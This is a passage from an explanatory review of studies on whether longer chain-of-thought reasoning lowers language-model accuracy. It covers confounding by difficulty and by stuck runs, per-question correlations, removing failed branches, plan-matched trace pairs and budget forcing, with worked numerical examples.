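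Length matters so little on easier and harder questions partly because accuracy has less room to vary there. If a model solves a question 90% of the time, the longer half of its traces can be at most 20 points less accurate than the shorter half (80% against 100%). At a 50% success rate, the gap could be as large as 100 points. Among the MATH-500 questions that Qwen3-8B solved more than three quarters of the time, it solved 84% on every attempt, so no gap is possible on those. Flat curves on easy questions therefore don't show that long reasoning works differently there.

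Going by the study's counts, only 23 of the 500 MATH-500 questions fall in the middle range for Qwen3-8B, and 36 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. On a test this easy, the choice of length could therefore change the overall score only slightly, and pooled data can hide a link between length and accuracy within individual questions. The Qwen3 result in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, where length hardly predicted errors, came from MATH-500, so accuracy could still depend strongly on length for a few dozen questions.

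If right traces cluster around a typical length, and wrong traces are more scattered and longer on average, accuracy will peak slightly below the average length of the right traces. This is about where the study found the peak. The peak describes where right answers tend to be found, and a model that aimed for that length might not get more of them.

Marjanović and colleagues caution that their curves are not evidence against test-time scaling, because a model may still need a longer trace to solve a problem that it cannot solve with a short one.

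### Runs that get stuck

Sampling one question repeatedly holds the question and the model constant, but the runs still differ in more than length. Su and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a way to study length with all other factors held constant. In one run the model may begin with a method that works, while in another it misreads a condition in the second line and spends thousands of tokens on the consequences. Such bad starts confound the comparison of length and accuracy between runs.

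Suppose a model answers one question 100 times. In 60 runs it finds a good approach at once, writes 3,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time. In the other 40 it gets stuck, writes 9,000 tokens and is right 30% of the time. The short runs are 60 percentage points more accurate, even though the question is the same. The example assumes that length has no effect on the answer, so extending the short runs to 9,000 tokens would leave their accuracy at 90%.

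The model gets 54 + 12 = 66 right answers out of 100. Suppose an experimenter stops every run at 3,000 tokens and takes the model's best answer at that point. The 60 smooth runs are unaffected, so any change in the number of right answers depends on how the last 6,000 tokens affected the answers in the 40 long runs.

| Effect of the last 6,000 tokens on the 40 long runs | Right answers among the 40 at 3,000 tokens | Right answers among all 100 if stopped at 3,000 |
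|---|---|---|
| No effect | 12 | 66 |
| They rescued 12 failing runs | 0 | 54 |
| They lost 24 right answers | 36 | 90 |

All three cases produce the same finished traces, with the same lengths and 60-point gap, but stopping early has a different effect in each. It leaves accuracy unchanged in one, lowers it by 12 points in another and raises it by 24 in the third. Sampling more traces would give a more precise estimate of the gap, but it wouldn't show which case is true. That requires information about what happens during a run, which researchers have sought by removing failed attempts from traces or by pairing long and short traces that follow the same plan.

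Marjanović and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results of very long traces. In one, the model starts with a wrong approach and keeps trying without ever finding the right one, so the early mistake leads to the long trace. In the other, the model finds the right answer, wrongly rejects it while checking, and ends with a different one, so the extra reasoning causes the error. They give an example trace of each, which shows that both happen but not how common each is.

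Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Re²*. They sampled 128 traces per problem from two small models and found that longer traces were less accurate, both overall and among traces for the same problem. When they read traces of different lengths for the same problem, the longer ones typically contained a critical mistake near the beginning.

They then tested whether early trouble was enough to cause failure. They cut wrong traces off after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length, had the model continue from the cut, and compared its accuracy with its accuracy from a fresh start. For most wrong traces, continuing from the first 20% already lowered accuracy significantly. If wrong traces usually went well until the model reasoned too long, continuing from the first fifth should have been about as accurate as starting fresh. The result therefore counts against the idea that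 wrong traces come mainly from the model finding the right answer and then losing it, at least for these two models and the competition problems they attempted.

Accuracy fell further when the model continued from later cuts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the longer a model follows an incorrect path, the more likely it is to fail. Each additional stretch of bad reasoning may make recovery harder. Alternatively, more runs may have already made their decisive mistake by the time of a later cut, which would produce the same trend even if the amount of text did no harm.

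Hassid and colleagues found signs of stuck runs by counting words such as "wait", "however" and "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction. On the mathematics problems, R1-32B averaged 352 of these words in wrong traces and 95 in right ones. Long traces contain more such words, so they also compared traces of similar length. Between 10,000 and 15,000 tokens, the averages were 279 for wrong traces and 171 for right ones. Most of the other models showed the same difference, but R1-670B did not on mathematics. Each length band mixes different problems, so difficulty could again contribute to the difference. Feng and colleagues, who compared traces for the same question, likewise found that the share of failed steps predicted correctness better than length did.

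### Choosing and training on short traces

Picking the shortest run can raise accuracy even if length itself has no effect on accuracy. In the example with 100 runs, a single run is right 66% of the time. The shortest of five runs is stuck only if all five are, which happens about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). The shortest is therefore right 89% of the time, and the longest only 35%. Hassid and colleagues found the same pattern, but in this example it arises without longer reasoning doing any harm.

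Their practical method applies this principle by starting several runs of the same question in parallel, stopping the rest once the first few have finished reasoning, and taking a majority vote among the finished ones. With three finished runs, it beat an ordinary majority vote over all the runs at every compute budget they tried, and was up to 33% faster. This is good evidence that longer runs of the same question are more likely to be wrong. But because the method only discards long runs and never makes the model reason more briefly, its success isn't evidence about what would happen if a run were forced to be short.

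Discarding long traces also discards right answers. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) measured the accuracy of the traces left after dropping those above a word limit. On the 2024 AIME, a 12,000-word limit removed 29.9% of traces, and accuracy among the remaining traces rose from 73.2% with no limit to 80.6%. Those figures imply that about 56% of the discarded traces were right, so dropping them helps only if another run can supply an answer. With an 8,000-word limit, accuracy among the remaining traces was 71.9%, lower than with no limit.

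Hassid and colleagues also tried training on short traces. They used QwQ-32B to generate ten answers to each of 1,000 questions, then built three training sets, one with the shortest answer to each question, one with a random answer and one with the longest. They trained a separate copy of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, which does not do long reasoning, on each set. Average accuracy on the three mathematics competitions was 57.9% after training on short traces, 56.3% on random ones and 56.0% on long ones. The model trained on short traces also used fewer tokens per answer, 16,706 compared with 17,729 for the random set and 18,094 for the long one.

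Here the researchers intervened by choosing which traces each copy learned from, while keeping the questions the same. The 32-billion-parameter model lost no accuracy on average after training on short traces and may have gained a little, which eases the practical worry that such a model might not learn to go back and correct itself. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such gain, scoring 18.0% after short traces, 18.2% after random ones and 16.8% after long ones.

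The experiment is weaker as a test of whether long reasoning lowers accuracy. The three 32-billion-parameter models differed by less than 2 points in accuracy and by about 8% in length, much less than the two- or threefold range among traces for one question. The training data also introduces run-level confounding. The shortest of ten answers is likely to come from a run that went smoothly, and the longest from one that got stuck, so the model trained on the shortest answers may have learned from better reasoning as well as shorter reasoning.

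## Removing failed attempts from reasoning traces

Even when traces answer the same question, other differences between runs can affect both length and accuracy, which confounds the comparison. To learn more, researchers have to examine what the extra text contains or change it. Feng and colleagues did both with ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini and several models from the Qwen3 and GPT-oss families.

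The study used 300 problems from HARP, a collection drawn from US mathematics competitions, with 50 from each of six difficulty levels. It also used the GPQA-Diamond science questions. Each model generated 16 traces per question. The study measured trace length in characters because models divide text into tokens differently.

### Subtracting each question's average

Statisticians call the study's method question fixed effects. For each question, Feng and colleagues took the mean length of the 16 traces and the share that were right, and subtracted both from every trace. What remains is how much longer a trace was than usual for that question, and how much better or worse it did than usual. They then correlated these remainders over all the questions at once:

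r = Σ (Lᵢⱼ − L̄ᵢ)(Rᵢⱼ − R̄ᵢ) / √[Σ (Lᵢⱼ − L̄ᵢ)² × Σ (Rᵢⱼ − R̄ᵢ)²]

L is a trace's length, and R is 1 if the trace is right and 0 if it is wrong. The letter i stands for the question and j for the trace, and a bar marks the question's mean. The invented example below has two questions with four traces each, and lengths are in thousands of characters.

| Question | Length | Right? | Length minus mean | Right minus mean | Product |
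|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 1 | −2 | +0.25 | −0.50 |
| Easy | 3 | 1 | −1 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Easy | 5 | 0 | +1 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Easy | 6 | 1 | +2 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Hard | 10 | 0 | −2 | −0.25 | +0.50 |
| Hard | 11 | 1 | −1 | +0.75 | −0.75 |
| Hard | 13 | 0 | +1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Hard | 14 | 0 | +2 | −0.25 | −0.50 |

The products add up to −2. The squared length differences add up to 20 and the squared differences in correctness to 1.5, so r = −2 / √(20 × 1.5) = −0.37. Correlating the raw lengths with the raw outcomes gives −0.58. The raw correlation is stronger because it also reflects differences in difficulty between problems.

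If a model gets a question right every time or wrong every time, "right minus mean" is zero for all 16 traces and the question provides no information. Feng and colleagues dropped such questions, so their correlations describe only questions that a model solved in some traces but not others.

For most models on both question sets, longer traces were less accurate than shorter ones for the same question. On HARP, this pattern was most consistent at the three hardest levels. Results were mixed at the easier levels, where longer traces were occasionally more accurate for some of the DeepSeek models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no significant correlation between trace length and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond as a whole. A logistic regression with a separate constant for each question agreed with the correlations wherever they were significant.

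Significance here establishes a direction more than a size. With 2,000 traces, a correlation of only about −0.04 passes the usual 5% threshold.

The subtraction also doesn't remove the effect of sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, because temperature varied across a question's traces. Feng and colleagues divided most models' traces among four temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found that reasoning models often repeat the same text endlessly at low temperatures. One model used in both studies, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, looped in 37% of its low-temperature responses to AIME problems. A looping trace is very long and rarely reaches an answer.

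Part of the correlation could therefore come from comparing a looping run at temperature 0.3 with an ordinary run at 0.8. Subtracting a separate mean for each question at each temperature would remove this effect. Looping is probably rarer at 0.3 than at the lowest temperatures Pipis and colleagues tried, so the effect is more likely to distort the correlation than to create it.

### The share of steps that a model abandons

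Feng and colleagues suspected that length was standing in for something else, namely the attempts that a model starts and gives up. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its own reasoning switched off, turn each trace into a diagram with one node per step and mark the nodes that belonged to failed attempts. From the diagram they calculated the failed-step fraction:

failed-step fraction = steps in abandoned branches / all steps

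A trace of 20 steps with 5 in abandoned branches scores 0.25. An attempt counts as "failed" if the model abandoned it, whether or not it was wrong. If the model never abandons an attempt, every step is marked as successful, even when the final answer is wrong.

A higher failed-step fraction correlated with lower accuracy in all ten models, on both mathematics and science. Length and the share of text spent checking earlier work correlated with accuracy less consistently. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mathematics, more checking correlated with higher accuracy.

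Length is the less precise measure because a trace can be long for good reasons, such as working through a problem in full or checking the work. Feng and colleagues also measured the shortest chain of steps from the problem to the final answer in each diagram. On mathematics, nearly all the models were more accurate when that chain was longer. A character count therefore combines one component of length that is associated with success and another that is associated with failure.

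The failed-step fraction may have an unfair advantage because Claude read each trace to the end before marking it. A trace that ends in a guess after several false starts probably collects more "failed" marks than one that ends confidently, so the score would partly reflect how the run turned out. Feng and colleagues reply that Claude never saw the correct answers, was asked only to draw the diagram, and was the weakest of the models at the competition problems they used for their next test. This makes it unlikely that Claude was grading the mathematics, but how confident the ending sounded could still have influenced its marks.

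### Choosing one trace out of 64

Feng and colleagues ran two tests of whether the correlation was causal. In the first, they had each model write 64 traces for every 2025 AIME problem and GPQA-Diamond question, then used a rule to pick one trace per question. Picking the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction raised AIME accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 points over picking one at random, and it helped every model on both benchmarks. Picking the shortest trace helped most models but not GPT-oss-120B on AIME.

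The study presents these gains as causal evidence because the candidates stay fixed and only the selection rule changes. But the rule only chooses among finished traces, as picking the shortest one does, so the gains show only that failed-step fraction predicts errors well, which the correlations had already shown. For example, if some traces ended with "I'll have to guess", avoiding those traces would raise accuracy, but deleting the sentence from them wouldn't correct any wrong answers.

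Selection by length also failed in one test, where taking the shortest of 64 traces reduced Qwen's accuracy to zero on a further 180 HARP problems. Feng and colleagues suspect that Qwen had seen these problems in training. The shortest of 64 traces may also often be a defective one that broke off almost immediately.

### Cutting failed branches out

The second test changes the traces. Feng and colleagues took 80 HARP traces in which DeepSeek-R1 had reached a wrong answer, and 160 from GPT-oss-120B. Claude located where a failed branch began, and the researchers prepared three versions of each trace. The first stopped right after the branch, the second stopped just before it, and the third stopped just before it but added a short summary of the failed attempt. The model then continued each version eight times with no token cap, so none of the failures came from reaching a length limit.

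They did this for the first failed branch in each trace and for the last. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

| | Branch kept | Branch removed | Summary instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.89% | 29.42% | 28.14% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.72% | 23.75% | 22.57% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.05% | 36.41% | 29.51% |
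| GPT-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.50% | 27.33% | 25.22% |

Removing the last failed branch more than doubled DeepSeek-R1's success rate and raised GPT-oss-120B's by about 11 points. Removing the first failed branch raised each model's rate by between 8 and 9 points. This was an intervention, because the researchers kept the question and the earlier steps the same and chose whether to include the branch. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt continues to bias a model's reasoning after the model backtracks.

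DeepSeek-R1 did almost as well when the failed branch was replaced with a summary as when it was removed entirely. For this model, the harm must therefore come from the full text of the attempt or from the position in which that text leaves the model. For GPT-oss-120B, however, a summary of the first branch was nearly as harmful as the full text, which is hard to explain if the number of tokens is what matters.

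### Going back to an earlier point

Removing a branch also returns the model to an earlier point in its reasoning, when it had committed to less. With wrong traces, going back tends to help no matter which text is removed.

The reason is easiest to see using the "potential" of a partial trace, which *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the chance that the model reaches the right answer if it continues from there. The paper estimates this chance by running 128 continuations. It proves that in traces that end right, the average potential never falls as the trace goes on. Over all traces, right and wrong, the average potential stays constant because it always equals the model's overall success rate. So in traces that end wrong, the average potential can never rise.

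Suppose a model chooses equally often between two approaches to a problem, one that succeeds 80% of the time and one that succeeds 20% of the time. Out of 100 runs, 50 end wrong, 10 of them after the good approach and 40 after the bad one. If the model continues those 50 wrong traces from just after the choice, it gets 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20 = 32% right. Cutting the traces back to just before the choice raises this to 50%. The same cut in the 50 right traces would lower the success rate from 68% to 50%.

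The gain in this example comes from choosing traces that are already known to have gone wrong. It doesn't depend on the traces being long or on either approach being an abandoned branch. Feng and colleagues edited only wrong traces, so cutting an equal amount of ordinary reasoning would probably have produced some of their 8 to 14 point gain. They didn't test that, and they didn't test removing failed branches from traces that reached the right answer. Some of those branches may have helped by ruling out an approach that the model would otherwise have tried later.

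The edit still shows that the text of these particular branches made success less likely, because the two versions differ in nothing else. But it probably overstates how much harm a typical failed branch does.

Results from Bachmann and colleagues suggest how common harmful stretches are in traces that reach the right answer. They counted sharp drops in potential in correct traces for 2024 AIME problems that a model did not always solve. These drops, often caused by an approach that looked promising but failed, appeared in 41% of the correct traces from the smallest Qwen3 model and 18% of those from the 32-billion-parameter one. Models can therefore recover from harmful stretches, and larger models may have fewer of them.

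### Adding bad reasoning instead of removing it

An experimenter can avoid the problem of going back by adding a failed attempt instead of removing one. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a problem either alone or with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The models started their answers from the beginning in every case.

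Being shown one wrong solution usually lowered the open models' scores on competition mathematics by 10 to 20 points. GPT-oss-120B, for example, fell from 61.0% to 48.5% on 21 problems from a 2025 Harvard-MIT contest. The strongest models lost less. On the same problems, GPT-5 fell from 91.1% to 84.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99.4%. On the 2024 contest, though, two of the weaker models did slightly better when shown a wrong solution.

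Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tasks. Cheng and colleagues also measured how similar answers were in the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24. The models' new answers were more similar to the wrong solution than answers written without it, even when the prompt said it was wrong. This is close to what Feng and colleagues describe, except that these wrong solutions were complete answers placed in the prompt, mostly written by other models, while a failed branch is an attempt that the model itself wrote and abandoned.

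In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted an unhelpful passage at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. The passage was either empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated question, a solution to a slightly altered version of the question, or an incorrect solution to the right question. All four lowered accuracy, but rambling did much less damage than a full passage of any other kind. When asked to judge the passages separately, most models could recognise the rambling, the unrelated solutions and the altered questions as unhelpful. They still tended to continue an unrelated line of thought once it was in their own trace.

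The four kinds of passage were not matched for length, so part of the difference could come from how much text each one added. The unrelated passages give clearer evidence, because they still disrupted the models when cut to a tenth of their length, and they disrupted the larger models more than the smaller ones.

### Errors in traces of the same length

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) controls statistically for length. It tests Qwen3-8B on logic grids, the Game of 24 and planning puzzles, where a program can check whether a branch could still lead to a solution and whether a step follows from earlier ones. Feng and colleagues had to use a language model to judge this from the trace.

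Among traces of the same length on the same kind of puzzle, abandoning a branch that could still have worked barely changed the odds of a wrong answer (a factor of 1.07). Deriving something that did not follow from earlier results multiplied those odds by 2.90. Rechecking a result when nothing had changed added text but was associated with lower odds of a wrong answer (a factor of 0.37).

These figures are some evidence against the idea that abandoned branches cause the harm. When Li and colleagues' model left a good branch, it usually found another route to the answer, so the main effect was that it used more tokens. Invalid deductions did more harm, because the model's checks caught fewer than a third of them and the final answer often depended on them. The failed-step fraction may therefore predict errors because runs with many false starts also tend to contain bad deductions. The comparison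 is still a correlation, and it matches traces by type of puzzle, not by individual puzzle, so harder puzzles could account for some of the 2.90.

Continuing to reason clearly caused failures in one situation, when the model had already found a correct solution. Depending on the task, between a sixth and a third of the failing traces contained a complete, correct solution at some point. The model kept searching or checking, and most of those traces then ended with a wrong answer or hit the token cap. But most traces in which the model continued after a correct solution still ended with the right answer.

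The content of a trace therefore matters a great deal, even at the same length. Cheng and colleagues found that correct solutions in the prompt generally raised accuracy while wrong ones lowered it, although both gave the model more to read. A developer who shortened traces indiscriminately would remove useful steps along with the failed ones. Length could still reduce accuracy indirectly, if a model that has to write more also makes more bad deductions or starts more hopeless attempts. Editing finished traces can't test that, because it changes text the model has already written, and the model still decides how much more to write.

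## Comparing long and short traces that follow the same plan

Cutting a failed branch out of a trace changes its content as well as its length. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to vary the length while keeping the reasoning the same. In one experiment, they compared long and short traces in which a model took the same approach to the same question. In another, they had traces rewritten in more words but kept the calculation the same.

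### Pairing a model's own traces

Wang and Reid sampled many traces per question from 25 models. They paired each short trace with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. For example, a model might use similar triangles to solve a geometry problem twice, once in 2,000 tokens and once in 3,500. Both traces have their natural length because the model generated them and stopped on its own.

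A Qwen3 model judged whether the plans matched. Wang and Reid hid the numbers from it so it couldn't just compare the final answers. On GSM8K, a program also checked that both traces performed the same operations in the same structure. That check doesn't work on the more symbolic problems in MATH-500, the main test, so the result there depends entirely on the judge. Wang and Reid therefore had a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, repeat the task on 6,065 of the MATH-500 pairs.

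The length effect is the accuracy of the long traces minus that of the short ones. Pairs in which both traces are right or both are wrong cancel out, which leaves:

length effect = (pairs where only the long trace is right − pairs where only the short trace is right) / all pairs

The table gives the MATH-500 results in percentage points, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Models | Qwen3 judge | Claude Opus 4.8 judge |
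|---|---|---|
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 [−1.0, −0.0] | −0.7 [−1.2, −0.1] |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | +1.9 [+1.0, +2.7] | +3.2 [+2.2, +4.3] |
| Models without long reasoning | +0.4 [−1.6, +2.3] | −2.4 [−4.6, −0.2] |

For the independently trained reasoning models, which include Qwen3, Phi-4 and gpt-oss models, the effect is −0.5 percentage points. In 1,000 pairs, there would be about five more where only the short trace is right than where only the long trace is right. Both intervals fall just below zero, so there may be a very small penalty, but an average penalty much above 1 point is unlikely.

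The longer traces did slightly better for the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. Models that other groups had built from the same base, teacher and recipe showed no such gain, so Wang and Reid attribute it to a peculiarity of DeepSeek's released weights. The gain is striking because this family's long traces are much less accurate in pooled data. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model's MATH-500 answers were right 91.1% of the time in the third-shortest tenth of its traces and 24.4% of the time in the longest tenth.

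Wang and Reid's statement that changing the judge only sharpened their findings holds for the two groups of reasoning models but not for the other models, whose estimate moved by 2.8 points and changed sign. On GSM8K, some of these other models did better with longer traces, and Mistral-7B gained 7.9 points.

The effect on MATH-500 may also be small because the questions are easy for these models. Results in *To Think or Not to Think* suggest that length could make much difference to Qwen3-8B's accuracy on only about 5% of them. If long traces were 10 points less accurate on 5% of the pairs and equally accurate on the rest, the overall effect would be −0.5 points, which is what Wang and Reid found. Long traces could therefore lose more accuracy on harder problems, even when they follow the same plan as the short ones.

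### What the raw correlation measures

For Qwen3-4B with reasoning on, Wang and Reid report a raw correlation of −0.252 between length and accuracy, which shrinks to about zero once the plan is fixed. They don't say which benchmark the raw correlation comes from, or whether it was computed across different questions or between traces of the same question. They attribute the raw correlation to "harder attempts", which could mean attempts at harder questions or runs that got stuck.

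If the correlation is pooled across questions, requiring both traces to answer the same question would remove part of it, even without matching their plans. Problem difficulty could then account for much of the fall. If the correlation is calculated within each question, the fall comes from matching the plans and from whatever else the pairing selects for. Wang and Reid don't report the length effect for same-question pairs with different plans, which would separate the effect of matching questions from that of matching plans.

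The raw and matched figures are also in different units: the raw figure is a correlation, and the matched figure is a difference in accuracy. Multiplying the correlation by the standard deviation of the right-or-wrong score converts it to a difference in accuracy. If Qwen3-4B got 90% of its answers right, that standard deviation would be √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, and a trace one standard deviation longer than average would be about 7.6 points less likely to be right. That is still far more than the matched difference of half a point, so the contrast is real, but it is smaller than it looks from the published numbers.

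### What the extra tokens contained

Two traces that follow the same plan can still contain different amounts of reasoning. In one, the model might restate each step, which only makes the trace wordier, while in the other it might substitute its answer back into the equation to test it, which adds reasoning.

Wang and Reid had a language model label the additional text in each long trace, without telling it which trace was right. They then compared pairs in which only the long trace was right with pairs in which only the short one was. Restating and elaborating were no more common when the long trace was right than when it was wrong, for any group of models. Checking was more common when the long trace was right, both for the DeepSeek models and for the independently trained ones. *ARBOR* likewise found that rechecking was associated with fewer wrong answers.

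A benefit from checking is consistent with a length effect of about zero, because gains and losses can cancel. Suppose the long trace wins 50 pairs and loses 50, and contains additional checking in 40 of the wins and 30 of the losses. Long traces with additional checking then have 10 more wins than losses, which offsets the 10 more losses than wins among the other long traces. An average near zero therefore doesn't mean that all added text is harmless. The labelling also doesn't establish that the checks caused the wins, because a check is easier to complete when the answer is right.

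### Rewriting traces in more words

The second experiment tested three Qwen3 models and OLMo-2-7B on eight benchmarks. Each model solved a problem, and then either the same model or Qwen3-32B wrote a concise and a wordy version of its trace. For a problem about a man who has 6 toys, buys 8, gives away 5 and doubles what remains, the concise version is three lines of arithmetic, and the wordy one describes the same three steps in full sentences. Wang and Reid replaced the numbers with placeholders, gave the model the question and one version, and had it complete the phrase "The answer is".

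To check whether a rewrite had kept the original computation, they used an algorithm on the five mathematical benchmarks and a language-model judge on all eight. The wordy version did better under at least one check in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The typical gain under the judge's check was 1 to 4 points.

The count of 25 is weaker evidence than it looks, because 20 of the combinations were tested under two checks and counted if either result was positive. If wordiness had no effect and each estimate were equally likely to be positive or negative, about 16 combinations would be counted if the two checks always agreed, and 21 if they were independent. The results also depended on the check. On GSM8K, all four models gained 2.1 to 6.9 points under the algorithm, while under the judge the results ranged from a loss of 1.9 to a gain of 2.7. On a coin-flipping puzzle, wordier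 text lowered one Qwen3 model's accuracy by 20.6 points and raised another's by 16.4.

Hiding the numbers probably favours the wordy versions. Without its numbers, the concise toy solution is a row of placeholders joined by arithmetic signs, while the wordy one still describes toys being bought, given away and doubled. When Wang and Reid hid the numbers more aggressively, the advantage of the wordy versions grew by a median factor of 3.24. Part of their usual advantage may therefore reflect how much of the text still makes sense without its numbers.

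They also tested padding by taking concise traces, based on reference solutions to GSM8K problems, and lengthening them to about 119 words with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Across six models, the padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Traces of similar length that spelled out the reasoning did better than the padded ones for every model, by 2 to 25 points. This kind of padding therefore does little harm but doesn't replace reasoning, although these traces are far shorter than many natural ones, which run to thousands of tokens.

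A version of the paper listed for ICML 2026 describes another test of content, which used quiz questions that reveal clues gradually. Naming a possible answer in the trace made the model at least 160,000 times more likely to give that answer. Whether the extra words helped or hurt depended on whether the answer they named was right.

### Why a rewritten trace is a different treatment

Rewriting a trace changes how many words the model reads, but not how long it reasons. The approach and any mistakes come from the first run, and the rewrite is supposed to preserve both. The model then has to answer immediately, without checking its work or trying another approach. When it reasons at natural length, by contrast, it writes every token itself, and each one can change what it does next.

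Models also don't naturally write text like these rewrites. In a pilot, Wang and Reid used a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed token according to how likely the model was to write it. The procedure rejected the first token of all 335 wordy rewrites, even when the same model had written the rewrite from a different prompt. An unusual first word doesn't make the rest of a trace unnatural, but the result supports their decision to rely mainly on the paired natural traces. The rewriting experiment tests wordiness, and its gains of 1 to 4 points don't predict what would happen if a developer gave a model a larger reasoning budget or forced it to continue.

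### When the plan is part of the harm

The paired traces have a different limitation. Wang and Reid treat the plan as a confounder, meaning that a bad plan makes a run both longer and more likely to be wrong. If so, holding the plan fixed is the right correction. But long reasoning could also do harm by giving a model more opportunities to abandon a good plan. The change of plan would then be a mediator, a step through which longer reasoning causes errors, and holding the plan fixed would exclude that harm from the comparison.

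Controlling for a mediator blocks the effect that the researcher wants to measure, as Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020) explain in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*. Adjusting for pregnancy in the earlier contraceptive pill example would do this. Matching on a mediator has the same consequence as adjusting for it statistically, according to Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) in *Not always towards the null*. If the whole effect passes through the mediator, the estimate is exactly zero.

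This could happen with reasoning traces. Suppose an experimenter runs a model on the same question 200 times, 100 with a small reasoning budget and 100 with a large one. The model starts every run with a good plan but abandons it more often with the large budget. In this invented example, its success depends only on whether it keeps the plan.

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the plan | 81 of 90 right (90%) | 54 of 60 right (90%) |
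| Abandons the plan | 3 of 10 right (30%) | 12 of 40 right (30%) |
| All runs | 84 of 100 right (84%) | 66 of 100 right (66%) |

The larger budget lowers accuracy by 18 points, but a researcher who compared only runs that kept the plan would find 90% in both columns and conclude that length had no effect. The bottom row is the right comparison here because the experimenter set the budget. In the earlier example, the separate rows for easy and hard problems were the right comparison because difficulty was fixed before the model started writing.

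Wang and Reid match finished traces, so their pairs tend to leave out runs in which the model abandoned the shared plan. The GSM8K check is especially strict, since a trace with an extra wrong operation would not match a correct trace without it. On MATH-500, the judge may have accepted some long traces that wandered and then returned to the plan, so the matching may remove only part of the effect of wandering. Their result is good evidence that wordiness does little harm on these mathematics problems, but longer reasoning could still lead models to wander off a good plan.

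### Evidence that models abandon good plans

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of wandering in QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. The models used 225% more tokens on average in wrong answers than in right ones, and switched between lines of thought far more often. Over 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one line of thought that, according to two other models, could have led to the right answer.

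The 70% figure is probably too high. In a validation test, the judging method wrongly approved about 18% of bad lines of thought. If its mistakes were independent, a trace with six bad lines of thought would have a 70% chance of having at least one approved (1 − 0.82⁶). Problem difficulty could also contribute to the link between switching and errors, since *SmartSwitch* (2025) found that premature switching becomes more common as MATH-500 problems get harder.

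An intervention in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* gives stronger evidence. It made switching words such as "alternatively" less likely during the first 600 tokens of each line of thought. QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, and gains for the other models and tests were between 0.6 and 2.7 points. On the AIME, the average number of switching words fell from 16.1 to 13.9, while the average gap between them grew from 460 to 516 tokens. Multiplying the number of words by the gap gives about 7,400 tokens before the intervention and 7,200 after, so the traces were probably about as long as before, even though accuracy rose.

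Longer reasoning does harm in this way only if it causes more switching and switching causes errors. The experiment supports the second condition but doesn't test the first, because it didn't vary the reasoning budget. In *Re²*, wrong traces often went wrong in their first fifth, which suggests that many bad plans come before the extra length. But in *ARBOR*, the model sometimes lost a correct solution by continuing to reason.

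Changing plans can also help. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million traces from small Qwen2.5 and Llama models. Spontaneous changes of strategy appeared in about 6% of them and usually coincided with lower accuracy. But when a model was told to reconsider answers it had been uncertain about, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.41 points. If longer reasoning gives a model time to replace a bad plan, comparing only traces with the same plan would hide that benefit too. The comparison can therefore be biased in either direction, as Smit and colleagues show for mediators in general.

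## Forcing models to keep thinking after they have finished

Budget forcing tests what happens when the same run goes on for longer, by making a model continue after it has tried to stop. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. The model reasons until it is about to write the marker that ends its reasoning.
2. The software blocks that marker, adds the word "Wait" to the trace and lets the model go on.
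3. The software does the same each time the model tries to stop, until it reaches a set number of extensions or tokens.
4. At the limit, the software inserts the end marker itself, and the model has to answer from what it has written so far.

To make s1-32B, Muennighoff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model. Budget forcing, which blocks the marker that ends the model's reasoning, raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30. The gains levelled off at six extensions, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into a loop.

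The added word also affects accuracy. When Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the marker twice and added nothing, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.2% on MATH-500 and from 57.6% to 55.1% on GPQA-Diamond. When they added "Wait" both times, accuracy stayed at 93.0% on MATH-500 and rose to 59.6% on GPQA-Diamond. Budget forcing therefore changes what the trace contains as well as how long it is.

Forcing an answer in the last step avoids much of the distortion that an ordinary token cap causes. In *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026), a 4,000-token limit cut off 96% of Qwen3.5-4B's GPQA-Diamond traces. Making the model answer at the cutoff raised its accuracy by 56 percentage points.

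### What a shared budget controls for

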